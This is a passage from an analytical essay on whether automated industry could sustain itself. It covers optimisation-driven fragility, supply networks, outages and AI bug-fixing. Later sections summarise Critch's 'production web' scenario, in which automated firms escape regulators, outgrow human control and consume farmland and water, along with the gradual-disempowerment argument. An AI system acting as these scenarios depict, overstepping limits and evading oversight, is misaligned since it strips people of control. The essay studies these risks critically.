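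The resources don't always transfer easily. Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro studied the equipment that American aerospace firms auctioned when they closed plants after the Cold War. Even allowing for its age, the equipment sold for far less than its replacement cost, and the most specialised machines lost the most value. Other industries can use a lathe, but they may have no use for a machine that shapes one kind of aircraft wing.

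Selection also favours whatever has scored well so far. If foundries compete on cost during thirty years without a drought, the survivors may all depend on cheap river water. Competition would have made them more alike and more efficient, with no effect on their ability to cope with a dry river. (Competition may also push firms to replace their workers, which is a separate matter from whether it makes industry sturdier.)

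### When variation pays

The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb coined the word *antifragile*, in his 2012 book of that name, for things that gain from shocks and variation, unlike robust things, which only withstand shocks. For example, a single restaurant is fragile, but he argues that restaurants as a group are antifragile because the failures of some improve the rest.

Taleb's mathematical version of the idea depends on the shape of a system's response. Suppose a system's benefit is the square of its exposure to something. Exposures of 1 and 3 give benefits of 1 and 9, which average 5. A steady exposure of 2 gives only 4, so the system gains from variation even though the average exposure is the same. If the benefit is instead the square root of the exposure, the varied exposures give an average benefit of about 1.37 and the steady one gives 1.41, so variation reduces the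 benefit. A response curve that bends upwards, like the square, is *convex*, and one that bends downwards, like the square root, is *concave*.

Variation helps some industrial machines and harms others. The power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed, so a turbine in its middle range can collect about 75 per cent more energy from equal periods of wind at 4 and 12 metres a second than from a constant 8. The damage to a ball bearing also rises roughly with the cube of the load, so a bearing that spends equal numbers of turns under loads of 1 and 3 wears out about 75 per cent faster than one under a steady load of 2. The same cubic relationship makes variation useful to the turbine, where it applies to energy, and harmful to the bearing, where it applies to damage.

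Convexity usually has limits as well. A wind turbine's output levels off in strong winds, and the turbine shuts down in a storm. A thing is therefore antifragile, in Taleb's sense, only over some range of shocks, and anyone who calls an entire economy antifragile should be able to state that range.

A system can gain from variation without becoming better organised. The turbine, for example, is no better built after a gusty day. To become better organised, a system has to keep what worked. Suppose a factory tries a new furnace setting each month. Half the settings would raise its monthly profit by £10,000 and half would lower it by the same amount, so their average effect is zero. But if the factory drops each bad setting after three days, it loses only about £1,000 on it. An average trial then gains £4,500 in the first month, and the factory can keep the good settings for years. Stopping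 bad trials early also makes the response convex, so if the effects of the settings varied twice as much, the average gain would double to £9,000.

### Order from noise

The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster had illustrated this in 1960 with an imaginary box of small cubes whose faces carry magnets. Random shaking brings the cubes into many arrangements, and the magnets hold some of these in place, so the cubes join into an elaborate structure. Von Foerster called this principle "order from noise".

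His picture helps explain why random shocks can be useful to a system stuck in a poor arrangement. Ashby's random settings correspond to the shaking, and his 45-degree limit to the magnets. But the order depends on the magnets as much as on the noise, and hard enough shaking would break the structure up. When applied to an economy, "order from noise" is only an analogy until someone identifies what holds the good arrangements together.

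The chemist Ilya Prigogine won a Nobel Prize in 1977 for his work on *dissipative structures*, patterns that exist only while energy flows through them. If someone heats a thin layer of oil from below, the heat at first spreads upwards without moving the oil. Once the bottom is hotter than the top by a certain amount, the oil begins to circulate in regular cells, which vanish when the heating stops.

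Robertson and Bond argue from the second law of thermodynamics that parts must eventually fail unless a larger system maintains them. Prigogine's work on dissipative structures shows that order can nevertheless arise and persist given a steady supply of energy, which an industry with sunlight or uranium has. The comparison between industry and these structures is otherwise loose. Heated oil keeps no record of past disturbances, whereas a factory that loses power for a day still has its machines and manuals. We cannot use the equations for heated oil to predict whether an explosion at a steelworks will lead to improvements.

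### What has to be in place

All these ways of improving through failure work best when failures are local. Ashby thought that surroundings with many closely linked variables would be the hardest for his machine, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that 20 machines each need a new setting, and that any setting has an even chance of working. If a fault in one machine upsets all the others, all 20 must hit a working setting at the same time, which takes about a million attempts on average. If each machine can keep its working setting while the others go on searching, about six rounds are enough. At one attempt a week, the first case would take about 20,000 years and the second about six weeks.

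Di Paolo describes a *multistable* system, which Ashby also proposed, as one made up of ultrastable parts. Such a system can reorganise one part at a time if the links between the parts are weak enough.

The system as a whole must also survive long enough to use the result. Aviation can learn from a crash because thousands of other aircraft are still flying, but if a lone factory on the Moon were destroyed, nothing would be left to apply the lesson. Something also has to preserve the lesson. The homeostat stores it in the position of a switch, aviation in reports and design rules, and a market in the firms that remain.

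Finally, the system needs spare resources for trials and repairs, and these cost money. Robertson and Bond cite a common engineering rule that the cost of a plant rises with its capacity to the power of 0.66. Under this rule, two half-sized plants cost about 27 per cent more than one large plant, but one could fail, or test a new design, while the other kept working. A system that scores its parts only on cost would choose the large plant and lose this advantage.

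### Can the loop close without people?

The homeostat reorganised itself, but it was a tabletop machine with four magnets. In aviation and chaos engineering, people diagnose the failures and design the changes. Software is the best place to test whether machines could take over that work, because a computer can try a correction in minutes and copy it everywhere at almost no cost.

AI systems have already found and corrected security flaws in software without human help, under contest conditions. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for such systems. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and together the systems found 54 of them and corrected 43.

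Outside contests, fixes have lagged far behind discoveries. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find flaws in important software, and it keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Garrity's own post, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), adds that total findings rose by 11,813 in two months while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

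The count of 217 is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the review against Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws for which maintainers had published a fix, whether or not they had replied to the report. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and used the review to advertise its products. Even 629 is only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported.

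Much of the delay comes from checking whether the flaws are real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. The company describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". It has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, so the maintainers have to do the checking instead.

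It is unclear how much of this checking machines could do themselves. Outside security firms judged 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 findings they examined to be valid, though that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to correct. The results were much worse for curl, a program that transfers data. Its maintainers published 34 reports, of which they rejected 19, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Curl may be an unusually hard case, since people have searched its code for flaws for many years. But a system that automatically changed code to fix 19 nonexistent flaws could easily introduce real ones.

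Anthropic has moved faster on its own software. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay quoted by Birchler (2026), in *AI thinks different*, that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports this figure alongside the 629 corrections in other people's projects. The two totals may count different kinds of problem, but part of the gap is probably because Anthropic can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer to agree. Neither source specifies how much of the work people did.

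A company that owns its code still needs people to fix it. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and their managers meeting in May as the company hurried to fix weaknesses that an Anthropic model had found in its products.

Several of the missing steps are becoming automatic. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) states that models can now help to develop fixes. From January 2027 the company will normally give maintainers 30 days, down from 90, to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the flaw. It will allow longer for software that is hard to update, such as that running critical infrastructure. *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this Anthropic product repeats its scans, tracks fixes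 and recognises old flaws that have returned. It therefore keeps the kind of record that the homeostat lacked.

A company that owned its code and trusted its tests could probably already let machines find and fix many routine flaws and install the fixes. This would be closer to repair than to further organisation, because a company can correct 18,000 flaws one by one and keep producing new ones at the same rate. To become better organised, it would have to work out why the flaws arose and change how it writes software, as aircraft designers changed their methods after the Comet crashes. The published counts of corrections don't measure whether any AI system does this unaided.

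Success with software would also be weak evidence about mines and factories. If a software fix fails, a computer can usually restore the previous version in seconds. A new type of bearing might run well for eight months before it fails and ruins the shaft it supports, and by then the factory may have fitted the same bearing to all its machines.

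## When do shocks break an optimised system instead?

If a factory fits the same new bearing to all its machines and the bearing starts to fail, it needs old bearings in a storeroom or a second factory that never made the change. Either would be *slack*, meaning stock, equipment or time that a system does not need on an ordinary day. Optimisation tends to remove slack because it costs money all the time but helps only in a shock. A warehouse of spare transformers adds to a power company's costs every year, and in most years the company uses none of them, so managers who judge the warehouse by last year's results will close it.

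This may be the strongest structural argument against an industry maintaining itself for long. Even if an industry could make all its own parts and repair everyday faults, pursuing output or profit might leave it unable to recover from an unusual fault.

### A forest tuned to its sparks

Carlson and Doyle study this problem in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with an imaginary forest on a 32 by 32 grid. Each square either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the share of squares that still hold trees after the fire, averaged over the places where the spark might land.

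With trees planted at random, the yield rises with density until trees cover about 59 per cent of the squares. Beyond that, most trees form one large cluster that a single spark can burn. A designer who leaves lines of squares empty as firebreaks can plant much more densely and get a yield above 90 per cent. In the main example, sparks are most likely near one corner, so the best design has many firebreaks there and large unbroken blocks of trees where sparks are rare.

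Carlson and Doyle call the result *highly optimised tolerance*. The forest loses few trees to the sparks its designer expected and many to others. Suppose a simpler forest has 900 trees in one block, where only 1 per cent of sparks land, and another 100 in ten blocks of ten, where the other 99 per cent land. The average fire burns about 19 trees. If the climate changes and sparks become equally likely to hit any tree, the average fire burns 811. The design is also sensitive to small flaws, because one tree growing in a firebreak can carry the fire across. A randomly planted forest produces less timber, but its losses don't depend in this way on where the sparks fall.

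The forest can become fragile without a far-sighted designer. Carlson and Doyle also start with an empty grid and add one tree at a time, always where it raises the expected yield most. This produces a similar pattern of dense blocks and barriers. An industry driven by optimisation might likewise arrive at cheap, specialised factories without anyone planning them.

Carlson and Doyle stress that the model does not realistically represent any particular system. They derive a power law for fire sizes, in which most fires are small but enormous ones are much more common than a bell curve would predict. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that a more general version of the model produces this power law only by assuming three others. The objection weakens the statistical claim more than the claim about fragility, since a forest tuned to sparks in one corner is vulnerable to sparks elsewhere however its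 fire sizes are distributed.

However, how fragile a system is depends on what it is optimised for. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly accept less than the maximum yield to protect against flaws and surprises. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* also considers a risk-averse designer, who would give up some timber to make the largest fires less likely. An optimised system is therefore most fragile when it is optimised only for average output under past conditions.

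### A supply network that fails all at once

Industry has many owners, each of whom chooses how much protection to buy. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces the forest's single designer with self-interested players who decide independently. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) studies independent choices in a setting much closer to industry, where a firm needs several inputs and stops producing if any is missing.

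In their model, each firm needs m different custom-made inputs, as an aircraft maker needs engines and navigation systems. It has n possible suppliers for each input, and its link to any one of them works with probability x. A link can fail because of a late shipment, a strike or a misunderstanding about the order. If a share r of suppliers are themselves working, any one of them delivers with probability xr. The chance that all n suppliers of an input fail is (1 − xr)<sup>n</sup>. In a very long supply chain, firms and their suppliers are in the same position, so the same share of both must be working:

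r = (1 − (1 − xr)<sup>n</sup>)<sup>m</sup>

Take two inputs with two possible suppliers each. One solution is always r = 0, where nobody can produce because nobody else can. To find any others, divide both sides by r and write u for xr, which gives

1/x = u(2 − u)<sup>2</sup>.

The right-hand side is largest when u is 2/3, where it equals 32/27. A working network is therefore possible only if x is at least 27/32, or about 0.844. At that value, 64/81 of firms, or about 79 per cent, are working. If x is even slightly lower, the only solution is that no firms work.

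The drop to zero happens only in an endless chain. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota tried to map its own supply network and reportedly got as far as the tenth level, identifying 400,000 items without finishing. Applying the formula ten times, starting from basic suppliers that always work, gives the results in the middle column:

| Chance that each link works | Firms working after ten levels | Firms working in an endless chain |
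|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.85 | 87% | 86% |
| 0.84 | 83% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 42% | 0 |
| 0.75 | less than 0.1% | 0 |

With ten levels, the cliff becomes a steep slope. A fall in x from 0.85 to 0.84 does little harm, but a fall to 0.75 stops almost everything.

The cliff also disappears if each firm needs only one custom-made input, or if firms can buy from whichever suppliers are working. This is another reason to prefer Ellery's simple machines, if they use standard parts that many factories can make.

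High closure, on the other hand, makes the problem worse. Elliott and colleagues prove that when one product is at the edge, every product that depends on it, directly or indirectly, is at the edge too. In a self-sufficient industry, steelworks need electricity, power stations need machines, and machines need steel, so one essential product at the edge would put nearly all the others there.

### Why firms end up at the edge

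Firms can strengthen their links by visiting suppliers, checking odd orders or finding alternatives, all of which cost money. The paper's main finding is that, across a range of conditions, firms' own choices bring the network to the edge of collapse. This happens when output is moderately valuable compared with the cost of strong links. If output is more valuable, firms invest enough to stay away from the edge, and if it is less valuable, the network does not function at all. The proof covers products with three or more inputs, and calculations suggest the result also holds for two.

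A planner acting for the whole economy would never choose the edge, because a little more investment in links there brings an enormous gain. But a firm pays the full cost of its own links, while much of the benefit goes to its customers and their customers. Competition weakens the links further. While supply is reliable and profits are high, new firms enter the market, profits fall, and firms have less reason to pay for strong links. The decline can stop at the edge, where enough firms fail that the survivors stay profitable.

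A network at the edge can still cope with isolated failures, such as a fire at one factory, but it cannot withstand a shock that slightly weakens all the links at once, such as tighter credit or crowded ports. Firms may remain at the edge even when they know such a shock is possible. Small subsidies for stronger links may not help, because firms respond by spending less of their own money.

The theorem does not establish which real industries are in this position. A collapse in the model also need not be permanent, since firms can rebuild their links, although this may take several quarters. If firms lose confidence and stop investing, the damage could outlast the shock, a form of hysteresis. The results also suggest that ownership matters for an industry without people, because a single automated planner would keep away from the edge of collapse, whereas thousands of competing automated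 firms might not.

### The shortages of 2020–2022

The COVID-19 pandemic weakened many links in supply chains at once. When it began, carmakers cancelled orders for computer chips, and chipmakers sold the capacity to electronics companies. Demand for cars then recovered faster than expected, and carmakers could not get enough chips. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would cut that year's production by 7.7 million vehicles and carmakers' revenue by $210 billion. By January 2022, more than 100 container ships were waiting to unload at Los Angeles and Long Beach. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's index of supply chain pressure peaked in December 2021 and did not return to normal until early 2023.

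People did the repairs. Dockworkers and lorry drivers cleared the ports, and buyers searched for other suppliers. In March 2021, a fire stopped a production line at a Renesas chip plant in Japan. Other companies sent staff to help, and the line restarted in about a month.

Toyota's experience supports the case for slack. Since the 2011 earthquake it had required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, and it kept its factories running for months after its rivals began cutting production. But stocks only delay a shortage if supply does not recover, and Toyota cut its planned production for September 2021 by 40 per cent.

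These shortages were severe, but production did not come close to stopping. The world still made about 80 million vehicles in 2021, roughly 9 per cent fewer than carmakers might otherwise have produced. Lean stocks were only part of the cause, because households stuck at home had also bought unusually large amounts of goods. The episode is good evidence that optimised supply chains recover slowly from a general shock, and some evidence against the idea that many of them are on the verge of collapse.

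### Tight coupling

Shocks can also break a system that is *tightly coupled*, meaning that a fault in one part reaches others before anyone can intervene. The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. He calls them "normal accidents" because they result from how the system is built, however good the staff and equipment are.

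At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a faulty valve let cooling water escape from the reactor. Pressure was falling in the core but rising in another part of the system, so the operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. Operators at a plant in Ohio had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had written a memo about it, but the warning was still moving slowly between departments when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Perrow doubts that better communication would have solved the problem, since American plants were already sending regulators about 2,000 reports of safety events a year. He also sees a drawback to loosening the connections between parts of a system, because the slack that absorbs shocks also muffles warnings.

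The main criticism, from Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, is that Perrow defines complexity and coupling too vaguely to predict anything. He classes aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He classes mining as loosely coupled, although it has always been dangerous. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, adds that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents.

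Leveson and colleagues also point out that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors with limited contact between them and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. This convincingly answers the claim that accidents are inevitable. But Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so optimisation may favour tighter coupling. An airline that cared only about this month's fuel bill, for instance, would want its aircraft closer together.

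In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) suggests that tight coupling also reinforces itself, because "tight couplings often require more tight couplings" to patch the problems they cause. For example, a factory that holds almost no stock and keeps running out of parts might connect its ordering software directly to its suppliers' computers. This would reduce the shortages, but an error at a supplier could then stop the factory within minutes. Critch makes the remark in passing and offers no evidence for it. Air traffic control is a clear counterexample, and so is Toyota, which responded to a shock by holding more stock.

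### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its automatic systems handle most hardware failures without human help, but on the night of 19 October 2025 one of these systems caused a failure it could not repair.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the system that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program writes plans that list the current addresses, and three copies of a second program, in separate locations, apply them. That night one copy was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it applied the plan, a newer one had taken effect. Another copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up. This removed every address for the database's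 main entry point in northern Virginia and left the records in a state that none of the three copies could correct.

Engineers found the problem within an hour and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, after repairing some of the internal tools they needed. But the disruption lasted fourteen and a half hours, because the first failure had set off others. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It now had so many to reconnect to that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, and the engineers tried several remedies before finding that they could fix it by limiting new requests and restarting some of the machines. Later that morning, automatic health checks began to take healthy equipment out of service, and the engineers had to switch off the automatic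 removal.

Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that American companies lost between $500 million and $650 million. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated that the outage affected more than 70,000 organisations and caused between $38 million and $581 million in insured losses worldwide (Claims Journal, 2025). Nine days later, Microsoft had an outage after a mistaken change to its settings. According to Actuarial Review, the controls that should have caught the mistake failed because of a software bug.

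Most of the programs involved in the AWS outage did what their designers intended, but at the wrong time or with out-of-date information. This fits the view of the safety researcher David Woods, whose slides for a seminar that December treat the problems of all modern layered systems as coordination problems, a point he attributes to his colleague Hochstein (Woods 2025).

The outage fits Critch's remark about patches less well. AWS disabled the faulty automation worldwide until it could correct the error, and planned to limit how much equipment a health check could remove at once, which loosens the coupling. The damage was also modest, at less than 1 per cent of what the American economy produces in a day. But the repair depended on engineers who could improvise and could keep working without the database.

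### When more safeguards stop paying

AWS's remedies also add things that someone has to maintain, including new checks and tests. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that whole societies get into difficulty this way. A society solves its problems by adding officials, specialists, rules and infrastructure, all of which use resources. It tends to adopt the solutions that achieve the most for the fewest resources first, so later ones use more and achieve less. Eventually upkeep uses so much that little is left for an emergency, and a shock the society could once have survived makes it collapse into a simpler form.

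The same can happen with safeguards in a factory. Suppose faults cost £100 million a year, and each new safeguard costs £10 million a year and halves the remaining losses. The first saves £50 million, the second £25 million and the third £12.5 million. The fourth would save only £6.25 million, less than it costs.

A manager who knew these figures would stop at three, so diminishing returns alone do not explain a collapse. Tainter argues that new problems keep arriving and a society cannot decline to solve them. His main example is the western Roman Empire, which paid for its growing army and administration by raising taxes and putting less silver in its coins. But the theory is hard to test because complexity and its benefits have no agreed units, which makes it easy to find diminishing returns after a society has fallen. The eastern half of the empire had similar institutions and lasted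 almost a thousand years longer. Tainter also recognised that a new source of energy can allow a society to sustain further complexity.

For an industry without people, the theory is most useful as a warning about upkeep. Every sensor, backup and repair robot needs repairs of its own, so with more safeguards, the industry must use more of its output to maintain itself. If its surplus is already small, adding safeguards could use up the reserves it would need in a disaster.

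### Could automated managers do better?

An automated manager need not be short-sighted. It could hold spare parts if its performance measure included rare losses, and it could keep an up-to-date map of all 400,000 items in a network like Toyota's. It could also place new orders within seconds of a supplier failing. Elliott and colleagues give this reply some support. They find that a quick response to a shock can prevent a collapse even in a fragile network, and that firms would hardly cut their own precautions in expectation of such help, as long as general shocks were rare.

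A fast response helps only if it is correct. AWS's health checks, for example, quickly removed equipment that was working. Hovy, who applies Perrow's framework to AI, expects different algorithms to interact directly more often, forming tightly coupled systems. If a thousand automated buyers responded to a rumoured shortage by doubling their orders, they could create a real shortage before anybody checked the rumour.

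Competition may also prevent a prudent manager from keeping reserves. Suppose a stock of parts costs £1 million a year and would save £30 million in a shock that has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year. The stock is worth having, because it saves £1.5 million a year on average. But there is a 60 per cent chance that no shock arrives for ten years, and until one does, a rival without the stock has lower costs. If the rival can use this advantage to drive the firm out of business within ten years, the reserves will probably be gone before anyone needs them.

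This outcome is not certain. Customers may pay extra for reliable supply, and investors may support a firm through years without a shock. Toyota kept its chip reserves for a decade in a very competitive industry. Governments can also require reserves, as they do for banks. Whether automated managers would keep enough slack depends more on such rules and on who bears the losses than on the managers' intelligence.

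A more specific danger of automation is that many factories might use copies of the same AI model. Suppose ten factories have different managers, each with a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a rare event. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten get it wrong is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. If the managers are identical and receive the same information, the chance is 1 per cent. Backups that share a weakness can also fail together. The space shuttle Challenger had a second seal in case the first one failed, but Leveson and colleagues point out that the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. They add that having a backup had made managers too confident about launching in cold weather.

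Using models from different companies would help, though perhaps less than hoped. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared the errors of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Answering test questions is very different from running a steelworks, but the result is a reason to doubt that ten good models would judge independently.

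Computers running identical software have already failed together on a large scale. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, so they could not receive the correction. Technicians had to delete the faulty file by hand, machine by machine. In a self-sufficient industry, robots would have to do that work, and they might be running the same software.

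## Why might nobody be able to stop it?

An automated industry could be hard to stop even if most people wanted to, because each owner might keep their factories running for fear of falling behind the others. Several writers argue that people could lose control of industry in this way without any machine taking over.

### Older claims that technology is out of control

Long before software could run a company, some writers claimed that technology had already escaped human control, even though people did all the work. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that modern societies had come to choose the most efficient method automatically in every area of life. He was in effect describing a whole civilisation as an optimisation-driven system. For example, if everyone agrees that the more efficient of two pumps is the right one, an engineer who seems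 free to pick either only has to read off the measurements.

In 2014 the geologist Peter Haff gave the name *technosphere* to the world's power grids, roads, farms, firms and governments, and the people who keep them going. Haff argued that most people can do little to change the technosphere and cannot leave it, because they would soon run out of food and water. But he also held that it must keep most people alive and able to function, because they are among its working parts. This makes it much less alarming than an industry that does not need people.

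A common objection is that such theories treat the result of countless human choices as an agent with a will of its own. The political theorist Langdon Winner examined these theories critically in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and looked for the human behaviour behind them. He described, for example, how people build a large system to serve some purpose and then adjust their purposes to suit the system. A power company with too many power stations might campaign to persuade households to use more electricity. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a similar point using the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through.

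The objection that the technosphere does not want anything is correct, but people might still be unable to stop it. A traffic jam results entirely from drivers' choices, yet no single driver can end it, and a driver who refuses to move makes it worse. Showing that industry could become like this requires explaining which choices would keep it going and why people would not change them.

### Processes that continue whoever runs them

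Andrew Critch offers such an explanation in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. He uses the term *robust agent-agnostic process* for a process that continues no matter which people, firms or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front choose the route, but who is at the front may change along the way.

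Critch observes that it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one member out of it. Similarly, correcting or shutting down one AI system or company might do little to stop a harmful process, and changing the conditions for all of them might be easier. He does not think all such processes are bad, and he advises against treating them as agents, so he avoids the mistake that critics found in the older theories.

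### The production web

To show how this could happen to industry, Critch tells a story about companies he calls the "production web". In the story, software firms sell management assistants that study a company's accounts, messages and working relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and it eventually replaces some chief executives. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so almost every industry adopts it.

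The most automated companies can negotiate and deliver faster than the rest, and they increasingly trade with one another. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they can operate "with no input from companies outside the web". One develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

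Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need to track the companies' activity. The companies also sell people many goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to bring a case against them because cases under American competition law depend mainly on showing harm to consumers. Even the companies' own directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

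By the end, the web no longer depends on people in any of the four ways. Software and robots supply the labour and knowledge, other companies supply the demand, and no government can withdraw permission.

Critch retells the story with some steps changed. In the second version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In the third, banks automate themselves and keep the companies as customers, while governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to loosen theirs or fall behind. People ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments can't find a way to do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them.

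The three versions are meant to show that the outcome doesn't depend on which jobs go first or whether the banks keep up. Critch writes that it does not matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, only that they eventually do. That is a fair summary of the logic, but a sceptic would dispute that governments would fall behind, and they do so in every version because Critch wrote it that way. The stories can therefore explain how the process might be robust, but they are not evidence that it is.

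In a fourth, much faster version, automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that take six hours to assemble and each produce five more factories a day. The number of factories could therefore grow sixfold daily, whereas Binder's most optimistic estimate for automated industry was a doubling every four to eight months. The slower versions do not require growth anywhere near this fast.

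### Competition as a control loop

Critch suggests that competition acts as a control loop that keeps making production faster and more automated, much as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees even when someone opens a window. If keeping human managers makes a company slower, it loses customers until it automates or closes. If a court bans one firm's management software, rivals sell something similar. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure and building AI systems that strongly prefer to keep people in charge, but he leaves open how much pressure would be tolerable.

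This loop is stronger when automation gives a larger cost advantage. Suppose a company makes a pump for £90 and sells it for £100, and an automated rival can make one for £85. If the rival cuts its price to £92, the first company can match it and still make £2 a pump. It has to automate or close only if the price stays below £90. Patents, loyal customers and licences can protect it for longer. The pressure would be much harder to resist if automation cut the rival's cost to £40 a pump.

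Governments have also broken such loops. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer and to restrict trade in them with countries outside the agreement. Manufacturers then had little to gain by moving to a country with looser rules, as companies do in Critch's third version, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals at a modest cost. A country that gave up automated industry might lose most of its growth, so it would have a much stronger reason to cheat.

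Competition could also weaken people's influence while they still seem to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. Those teams could win by being more efficient, even if their work reflected human values less well. A growing share of important work would then depart from what people value, even though a person had approved all of it.

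### Why institutions serve people

Haff thought the technosphere had to provide for people because it needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks what would happen if that need disappeared. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people can vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. AI could remove the second reason even if no laws changed.

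Companies pay wages because they need workers, and workers' spending gives companies a reason to make what people want. If AI did the work more cheaply, most people would lose their bargaining power as workers and much of their influence as customers.

States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that raised its money from automated companies and relied on automated security forces would have much less to fear from its citizens.

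Culture has always depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, so a belief that kills its followers or leaves them unable to work usually doesn't spread far. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and also passed ideas to one another, a belief could spread widely while harming the people who held it.

Kulveit and colleagues worry most that these changes would reinforce one another. Today people can often use one system to correct another, as when voters make a government regulate companies or a newspaper exposes a corrupt minister. People without wages would have less money to support newspapers and political campaigns. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would be reluctant to restrict them, and AI-written media might persuade people that this was reasonable. People could permanently lose their influence in this way even if no AI system tried to take power.

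But institutions also look after people whose labour they do not need. Rich countries support pensioners and people with severe disabilities who will never work again. Norway earns a great deal from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. These cases show that good institutions can survive when some people do not work, or when one source of income needs little labour. They are less reassuring about a world in which nobody's labour matters, because pensioners have working relatives, and Norway still needs Norwegians to teach its children and defend its borders.

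### Where is the resistance?

Jedlička criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, but people who saw themselves losing influence would presumably organise to resist. They would also act on what they expected to happen, as customers do when a rumour starts a bank run. Jedlička therefore thinks the fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology does, and calls this disruption a "social singularity".

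This is a strong objection to any forecast of smooth decline, but a weaker one to a warning about what will happen if people don't act, which is largely what Kulveit and colleagues intend. Conflict can also speed up a technology. In one of Jedlička's own examples, the success of the American atomic bomb project led governments and companies to spend far more on science with military uses.

Workers might also wait too long to act. Miners who strike while the mine needs them can stop it within a day. Once robots do the digging, the miners can still vote and protest, but they lose the power to stop production, which made earlier labour movements so effective.

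In a related reply, the blog post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (a set of rough notes) argues that a gradual danger gives people time to study it and respond with the help of powerful AI, so it may be better to leave most of the work until later. This would be good advice if people kept their influence until the danger was obvious, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would lose some influence at each stage.

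### Would owners stop their own companies?

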